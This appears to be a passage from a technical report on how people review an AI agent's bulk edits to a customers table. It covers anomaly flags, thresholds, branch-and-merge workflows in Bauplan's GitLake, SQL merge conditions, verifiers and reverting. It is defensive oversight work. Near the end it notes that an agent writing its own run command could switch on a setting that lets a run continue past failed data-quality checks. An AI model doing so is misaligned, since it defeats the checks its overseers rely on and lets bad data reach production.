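Meta also uses its risk score to decide which code changes can skip human review and go through an automated reviewer instead. It has published figures on actual incidents, but not from randomized trials. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by the automated system caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and that engineers reversed them a third as often. The system selects low-risk changes, so they should cause fewer incidents even if its review finds nothing. Meta (2025) also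 says that it merged more than 10,000 changes with "minimal production impact" during a 2024 event when it would previously have frozen its code.

Engineers had complained that the extra reviewers often lacked the right background, so Paraspatki and colleagues tested a new way of selecting them in a follow-up trial with 5,372 code changes. The recommended reviewers wrote 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes, but the share of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not differ significantly.

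To train a risk score like Meta's, the company with the customers table would need a record of many past data changes and the errors they caused, which few companies are likely to have.

### Flags for changes in data

An anomaly flag is an automatic mark on a row, column or change that looks unusual or risky. Many flags work without a trained model, because they compare the data with a rule or with its earlier state. The main kinds give these results for the country codes:

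| Flag | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | More or fewer rows than expected | No flag |
| New nulls | Values that have become empty | No flag |
| Broken keys | Missing or duplicate ids | No flag |
| New values | Values the column has never contained | Flags GE only if no customer had it before |
| Distribution shift | A large change in how common a value is | Depends on the threshold |
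| Scope | Changes outside the requested rows or columns | No flag |

The flags without a result are still useful. They confirm that the agent didn't delete customers, empty the column or damage the ids.

Krasnik (2021), in *What to Look for with Data Diffs*, describes a correction that fills the expected number of empty values but sets them all to 1, which suggests a faulty calculation. Krasnik also recommends checking whether anything changed for users a new feature shouldn't affect.

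For the country codes, that means looking for changes to customers who already had a valid code:

```sql
SELECT b.id, b.country AS old_country, a.country AS new_country
FROM customers_before b
JOIN customers_agent a ON a.id = b.id
WHERE b.country IS DISTINCT FROM a.country
  AND b.country IN (SELECT code FROM country_codes);
```

The query should return no rows. If the agent had correctly changed GA to US for a customer in Atlanta, the query would still return that row. The flag would be worth reading anyway, because the reviewer would learn that "GA" is ambiguous.

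### Where the thresholds come from

Flags for counts and distributions need a threshold. Buster includes several in the instructions for its review agent:

| Change | Buster's assessment |
|---|---|
| Row count up by more than 200% | Critical |
| Row count down by more than 20% | Significant decrease |
| Row count down by more than 50% without explanation | Critical |
| Share of empty values up by more than 5% | Significant |
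| Share of empty values up by more than 10% | High severity |
| Any change below 10% | "Normal variance" |

Buster gives no source or calculation for these numbers. They seem to be rules of thumb for tables rebuilt with new code, where a faulty join can multiply the rows. In Buster's example, a table grows from 125,000 rows to 3.75 million, which almost any threshold would catch.

These thresholds are far too loose for an agent's edits to a customers table. If the agent deleted 15,000 of the 200,000 customers, the 7.5% loss would count as normal variance. The 8,000 country changes affect only 4% of the rows. Buster's agent might still report the deletions as unexpected, but the thresholds wouldn't help it do so.

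If only the agent writes to a branch, there is no normal variance to allow for, and the request is a better basis for setting thresholds. For example, correcting country codes should not delete any customers or erase any phone numbers, so the threshold for both should be zero.

Distribution shifts are harder to judge because the company wants the distribution to change. Google's TensorFlow data validation library for machine-learning data measures the shift in a column of categories as the largest change in any one value's share of the rows. Its guide says that finding the right threshold takes domain knowledge and experimentation. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* describes the same check in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with a default threshold of 0.3, but doesn't explain why the default is 0.3.

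With that default, the check could never flag the agent's change. Even if the agent had given all 8,000 customers the same code, that code's share would have risen by only:

8,000 / 200,000 = 0.04

The 360 Georgia rows raise the share of GE by 0.0018. Google Cloud lets users set a lower threshold for each column, but one low enough to flag this increase would also flag the correct move of 1,420 customers to DE.

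Relative growth is a better signal here. If five customers had GE before and 365 have it now, that is a 73-fold increase, while a gain of 1,420 customers in a country that had 20,000 is an increase of only 7%. A reviewer could sort the codes by growth and read the top 20, which avoids choosing a threshold. But if the company already had 3,000 customers in Georgia, 360 more would be an increase of 12%, and GE might not be near the top.

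### How many flagged rows are wrong

A flag on individual rows could help to find scattered errors. Suppose one catches 80% of the 40 scattered errors but also marks 5% of the 7,600 correct changes. Leaving the Georgia rows aside for now:

Errors flagged: 0.80 × 40 = 32

Correct rows flagged: 0.05 × 7,600 = 380

Share of flagged rows that are wrong: 32 / (32 + 380) ≈ 7.8%

The reviewer gets 412 rows, of which about one in 13 is wrong. The proportion is this low, even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, because there are 190 times as many correct rows as scattered errors.

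The flag is still useful because the 412 flagged rows contain 32 scattered errors, roughly 16 times as many as the two or so expected in a random sample of 412 changed rows. Reading the flagged rows takes about 3.4 hours at 30 seconds each. But a reviewer who recognises 40% of the errors would find only about 13, and a long run of false alarms could make them less attentive.

Reducing false alarms does more to shorten the list than catching more errors. If the flag caught all 40 errors at the same false-alarm rate, 9.5% of the flagged rows would be wrong. Here is the effect of fewer false alarms if the flag still catches 32 errors:

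| Correct rows wrongly flagged | Rows to read | Share that are wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 412 | 8% | 3.4 hours |
| 1% | 108 | 30% | 54 minutes |
| 0.1% | 40 | 80% | 20 minutes |

A stricter flag marks fewer correct rows but usually misses more errors. Adding more flags has the opposite effect. If six independent flags each mark 2% of correct rows, together they mark about 11% of them, or nearly 870 rows.

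If there are too many flagged rows to read, the company has to rank those too. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a method from aerospace and other safety-critical industries. The method multiplies the severity of a failure by its probability and by exposure to it. For the customers table, this could put the customer with the $2 million delivery first.

### Errors that look normal

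Many flags pick out whatever is rare, so they can miss a systematic error that repeats across many rows. Suppose a reviewer flags each changed row whose pair of old and new values appears in fewer than ten changed rows. In the earlier stratified sampling example, this would flag 600 rows, including 28 of the 40 scattered errors. It would flag none of the Georgia rows, because the same change appears for 360 customers.

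A flag that compares columns can be more useful. If most of the Georgia customers have US phone numbers, a flag for country codes that don't match the phone number would mark most of the 360 rows. It would also mark correct rows for people who moved abroad and kept their old phone numbers.

Suppose the flag from the previous calculation can't tell the Georgia rows from correct ones and marks 5% of them too, or 18 rows. The full result is then:

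| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes | 380 | 7,220 |
| Georgia errors | 18 | 342 |
| Scattered errors | 32 | 8 |
| Total | 430 | 7,570 |

The reviewer may recognise the mistake in one of the 18 flagged Georgia rows and use a query to find the other rows it affects. Otherwise, 350 of the 7,570 unflagged rows stay wrong, an error rate of 4.6%, which is only slightly below the 5% rate for the whole change.

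Unflagged rows may therefore still contain errors that nobody has checked for. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people regularly review a sample of unflagged cases to estimate what the flags miss. Here too, a random sample of 60 rows would very probably include a Georgia row.

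Reviewers may not read even the flagged rows. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. An approval should therefore include how many rows the software flagged, how many of those people read, and how many unflagged rows they sampled.

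## Approving a merge by its code and checks in GitLake

A reviewer can approve the program that changed the data and a set of conditions that the result must meet, instead of choosing which of 8,000 changed rows to read. The company Bauplan makes a data platform for AI agents that supports this kind of review. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's versioning layer, which keeps agents on branches and leaves the merge into production to people. Three of the paper's six authors work at Bauplan.

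### How a change reaches production

Bauplan is a lakehouse, a system that keeps large tables as files in cloud storage and runs separate programs to process them. Each change to a table creates a new snapshot of it. A commit in GitLake records the current snapshot of every table, and a branch points to a commit. A merge only updates these records, so it is quick even for large tables.

Dolt and Git4Data let an agent edit single rows, but according to Bauplan's *Branching workflows*, data in Bauplan changes only when someone runs code. The code is usually a pipeline, a series of SQL or Python steps that each turn one or more tables into a new one. Suppose the company's pipeline writes the customers table and then a table of customers per country. If it failed after writing the first, production would have new codes in one table and old totals in the other. GitLake avoids this by running the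 pipeline on a temporary branch. If the run succeeds, all the new tables appear in production at once. If it fails, production doesn't change, and people can inspect the failed branch.

Sheng and colleagues publish a short program that controls the whole process. Adapted to the country codes, it looks like this:

```python
old_main = client.get_commits(ref="main", limit=1)[0]
branch = client.create_branch("fix_countries", from_ref="main")
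result = client.run("country_pipeline/", ref=branch)

if result.success() and verification_passed():
    client.merge(branch, into="main")
    client.delete_branch(branch)
```

1. The program notes the latest commit on main, so that it can find the old data later.
2. It creates a branch from main and runs the pipeline there.
3. It checks that the pipeline finished without an error and that `verification_passed()` returns true.
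4. If both hold, it merges the branch into main and deletes it. Otherwise, main doesn't change.

The pipeline would finish without an error even with 360 wrong Georgia rows, so whether the branch is merged depends on `verification_passed()`, which Sheng and colleagues leave to the user to write. Their example merges as soon as this function returns true, although they write elsewhere that agents' work reaches production only through a "human-approved merge". *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) describes the order more clearly. The platform runs the checks, then an engineer reviews the branch and merges it. To enforce this, a company can deny the agent permission to merge into main.

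The engineer may have to write queries to see the changed rows. The comparison command in Bauplan's *Data Branches* tutorial shows which tables exist on one branch but not the other. The customers table exists on both, so such a comparison would not show the 8,000 changes.

### Many branches and few conflicts

Sheng and colleagues report that organisations using Bauplan create up to hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and that 95% of new branches take about 80 milliseconds or less to create. Many of these are probably temporary branches for pipeline runs, so the weekly count doesn't show how many changes a person reviewed.

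About ten in 100,000 merge attempts run into a conflict. Conflicts are rare because pipelines generate the tables from code, so two changes conflict only if they are made to the same code at the same time. The low conflict rate is little evidence that the merged data is correct, since wrong values can merge without a conflict, as in Dolt.

A merge without a conflict can destroy correct data. In an example from Bauplan's *Conflict Management*, two people write different tables under the same name, one after the other. Both merges succeed, and the later table replaces the earlier one without a warning.

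Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, found another case with Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of events that break its rules. Suppose a run updates the customers table but fails before it updates the totals, and its branch stays open for inspection. A second agent starts a new branch from it, does unrelated work and merges into main. Production now has the new customers table and the old totals, which the temporary branch should have prevented. Hiding failed branches would solve this, but then agents couldn't reuse the steps that had worked. The GitLake paper leaves the choice to future work.

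### When people can't review every merge

Sheng and colleagues warn that verification "will soon be the bottleneck", because agents can produce analyses faster than people can review them. Suppose an organisation creates 200,000 branches a week and only 1% of them need a person's approval, at half an hour each:

200,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 hours = 1,000 hours

That is full-time work for about 25 people.

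*Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Tagliabue, 2026) proposes answering some questions without merging anything, and presents a prototype that runs one question against many branches. The prototype gives a number for each branch, shows lists as a diff, and answers yes-or-no questions with true, false or mixed. The idea comes from supervaluationism, an approach in logic that counts a vague statement as true if it holds under every acceptable way of making it precise.

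Suppose three agents each correct the country codes on their own branch. If all three branches have more than 20,000 customers in Germany, a manager who asks whether there are more than 20,000 gets a reliable enough answer before anyone has chosen a branch. If one branch has 5 customers in Georgia and the other two have 365, a reviewer knows to check the Georgia records. But agents that share a model may all make the same mistake with Georgia, and the prototype would then show no disagreement.

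Tagliabue tested the prototype's speed on up to 50 branches but did not test the quality of its answers. One complex query ran 12 times as fast as querying each branch separately, but a simple count took twice as long. A yes-or-no question took about 11 milliseconds regardless of the number of branches, because the prototype stops as soon as two branches disagree. Querying across branches doesn't help a company that has to act on the data, since it can send a parcel to only one country even if the branches disagree.

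### Three conditions for the country codes

For changes that must reach production, people can approve conditions instead of rows. The three queries below check such conditions using customers_before and customers_agent, the copies from earlier sections. The merge can go ahead only if all three return no rows.

The agent must not have changed anything except free-text countries:

```sql
SELECT COALESCE(b.id, a.id) AS id
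FROM customers_before b
FULL JOIN customers_agent a ON a.id = b.id
WHERE a.id IS NULL OR b.id IS NULL
   OR (a.name, a.city, a.phone) IS DISTINCT FROM (b.name, b.city, b.phone)
   OR (a.country IS DISTINCT FROM b.country
       AND b.country IN (SELECT code FROM country_codes));
```

Every customer must have an official country code:

```sql
SELECT id, country
FROM customers_agent
WHERE country IS NULL
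   OR country NOT IN (SELECT code FROM country_codes);
```

The IS NULL line is easy to forget. Without it, an agent could satisfy the condition by setting every country it didn't recognise to NULL, because NOT IN doesn't return NULL values.

The code must also fit the city. This needs a reference table, here called world_cities, with a line for each country that has a city of a given name:

```sql
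SELECT a.id, a.country, a.city
FROM customers_agent a
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM world_cities w WHERE w.city = a.city)
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM world_cities w
                  WHERE w.city = a.city AND w.country = a.country);
```

| Condition | 360 Georgia errors | 40 scattered errors | 150 missed rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changed | None | None | None |
| Official codes only | None | None | All |
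| Code fits the city | Those with a listed city | Those whose listed city isn't in the new country | Those with a listed city |

The condition on other changes catches none of the errors in the example, but it would stop a merge that deleted customers or overwrote phone numbers. The city condition would return customers in Atlanta with the code GE, and a customer in Kinshasa with CG. Even one Atlanta row would block the merge and alert the reviewer to the other meaning of "Georgia". But the query skips customers whose city is blank or misspelled. It can also return customers whose country was wrong before the agent started, and someone would have to decide whether those should block the merge.

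### A program or thousands of separate judgements

Conditions test the result of a change. Whether a person can also review its cause depends on how the agent chose the values. It may have written a short program, such as:

```sql
CASE country
  WHEN 'Deutschland' THEN 'DE'
  WHEN 'Georgia' THEN 'GE'
  -- about 300 more spellings
  ELSE country
END
```

A person can review this program instead of the rows. The line for "Georgia" sets the code for all 360 customers, including those the reviewer never looks at. The ELSE line leaves any spelling that isn't on the list unchanged, so the reviewer can also see what the agent will miss. The review happens before the rules reach production, much like the review of Claude Code's plans, which people reject far more often than single commands.

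The reviewer should run the program on the old table and compare the output with the branch, to confirm that the program produced the data. Any difference means that the program doesn't fully explain the change. For example, if the program has one line that handles "Holland" but the branch missed 62 customers with that spelling, the output will differ from the branch, unless those entries contain something like an invisible space.

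Alternatively, a language model may have chosen the country for each row separately, using the customer's address and perhaps their past orders. This could well be more accurate, since the model might give US to a customer in Atlanta and GE to one in Tbilisi. But the code would contain little more than an instruction to ask the model for each customer's country. It wouldn't show how the model chose each value, so the rows would be the only evidence of whether the values are right. The reviewer would then need samples and flags as well as conditions. If the model also wrote a reason for each choice, someone would have to read 8,000 reasons and check them against the data.

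The difference also affects how to merge. In the "data-first" procedure that Bauplan describes, people inspect the tables on the branch and merge those same tables. In its "code-first" procedure, they approve the code, and the pipeline runs again on the latest production data. The second run doubles the computing time, but it repeats the checks and includes customers who signed up in the meantime. The code-first procedure suits a fixed program. If a model evaluates the rows again, its answers may differ, so the company should merge the rows that people reviewed.

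Bauplan's rule that only code changes data doesn't remove this problem. The platform cuts its functions off from the internet, so they can't call a language model hosted elsewhere, but an agent could still make its judgements outside the platform and import them as a file. The import code would be short and easy to approve, but it wouldn't show why a customer got GE. *Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that imports made up 40% of imports, queries and pipeline runs combined in a sample of Bauplan's logs from May 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of the imported files contained a model's judgements.

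A long program can be just as uninformative. A script with 8,000 UPDATE commands, one per customer, is only another way to write out the rows.

If a program handled the clear cases and the agent judged only "Georgia", "Guinea" and "Congo" row by row, the reviewer would have to read 391 rows (360 + 22 + 9). At 30 seconds each, that would take a little over three hours, compared with 67 hours for the whole change.

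### Data contracts and "proof-carrying" agents

Bauplan lets users attach some conditions to the tables themselves. Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Usual Type(s)*, call these data contracts. A contract lists a table's columns, the type of each, whether it may be empty and, if needed, which values it may contain. The software enforces it at three points:

- While someone writes Python code, a standard type checker can report obvious mismatches.
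- Before a run starts, the platform checks that each step provides the columns and types that the next one expects.
- During the run, it checks the actual data before saving it.

A contract that allows only official country codes would do the same job as the second condition above. Montana and colleagues have seen four kinds of failure in production, such as dropped columns and changed types. They explain how contracts handle these failures but don't measure how many contracts prevent.

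In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) propose checking task-specific conditions with a verifier, a function that examines a branch and returns true or false. A branch may merge only if the verifier returns true. The name refers to proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s in which an untrusted program comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. The "proof" here is weaker, since the verifier runs tests that the data's owner chose. Tagliabue and Greco say that these tests concern the business context more than formal properties.

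Tagliabue and Greco tried the idea on one simulated failure. A two-step pipeline for New York taxi data crashed because the NumPy and pandas packages were incompatible, and an agent had to find the cause and repair the pipeline on a branch. In a sample run, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, queried the data and created branches for debugging. Other models, including GPT-5-mini, failed without disrupting production. Tagliabue and Greco give no success rates and call the work a feasibility demonstration. The test shows that a branch can keep a failed repair out of production. Because the failure was an obvious crash, the test doesn't show whether a verifier would catch wrong values that look plausible.

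Schneider and colleagues use stricter verifiers to train and test agents. They had a language model generate 780 tasks and checks for their results. In one task, the agent must build a table of subway trips between pairs of stations. The verifier computes the same table from the source data and compares the two. This works because the task specifies the calculation. The request for two-letter country codes doesn't specify how to handle "Georgia", so a verifier could not compute the right answer from it.

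The agent also shouldn't control whether the checks apply. By default, a failed check stops a Bauplan run, but Bauplan's *Data Quality Expectations* describes a setting that lets the run continue. An agent that writes its own run command could use that setting.

### Reverting a bad merge

Checks cover only what someone thought to write. A company that never considered the US state of Georgia might have no city condition, and its merge would pass every test. Tagliabue and Greco's answer is that people can always return a table to an earlier commit. In GitLake this takes one command:

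```python
client.revert_table(table="customers", source_ref=old_main.hash,
                    into_branch="main")
```

Being able to revert a merge is a good reason to accept less checking when someone will notice an error quickly and nothing else depends on the data yet. Reverting works less well after later writes to the table. Suppose the company discovers the Georgia error after three weeks, during which 900 customers signed up and 2,000 changed their address. Reverting the table would remove those signups and address changes from production, along with the 7,600 correct country codes.

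Bauplan recommends reverting the table on a separate branch, running the corrected pipeline there and merging the result. This preserves the later changes only if the pipeline can rebuild them from its sources. Bauplan also warns that the method assumes nobody else writes to the table before the merge. For a systematic error, changing only the affected rows is safer. The company can use the old snapshot to find everyone who typed "Georgia" and still has GE, and change their rows to US. It can't do this for the scattered errors until it knows which rows contain them.

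The command also restores only one table, so the totals per country would still be wrong, as would any copy of the customer list in another system. If the company has already sent out parcels, invoices with the wrong tax or reports to the authorities, restoring the data can't take them back.

The company can reduce this risk by waiting a few days after the merge before sending deliveries and invoices to the customers whose records changed. During that time, it could ask the 391 customers with ambiguous countries to confirm their addresses, which would also settle the rows where the city is blank.
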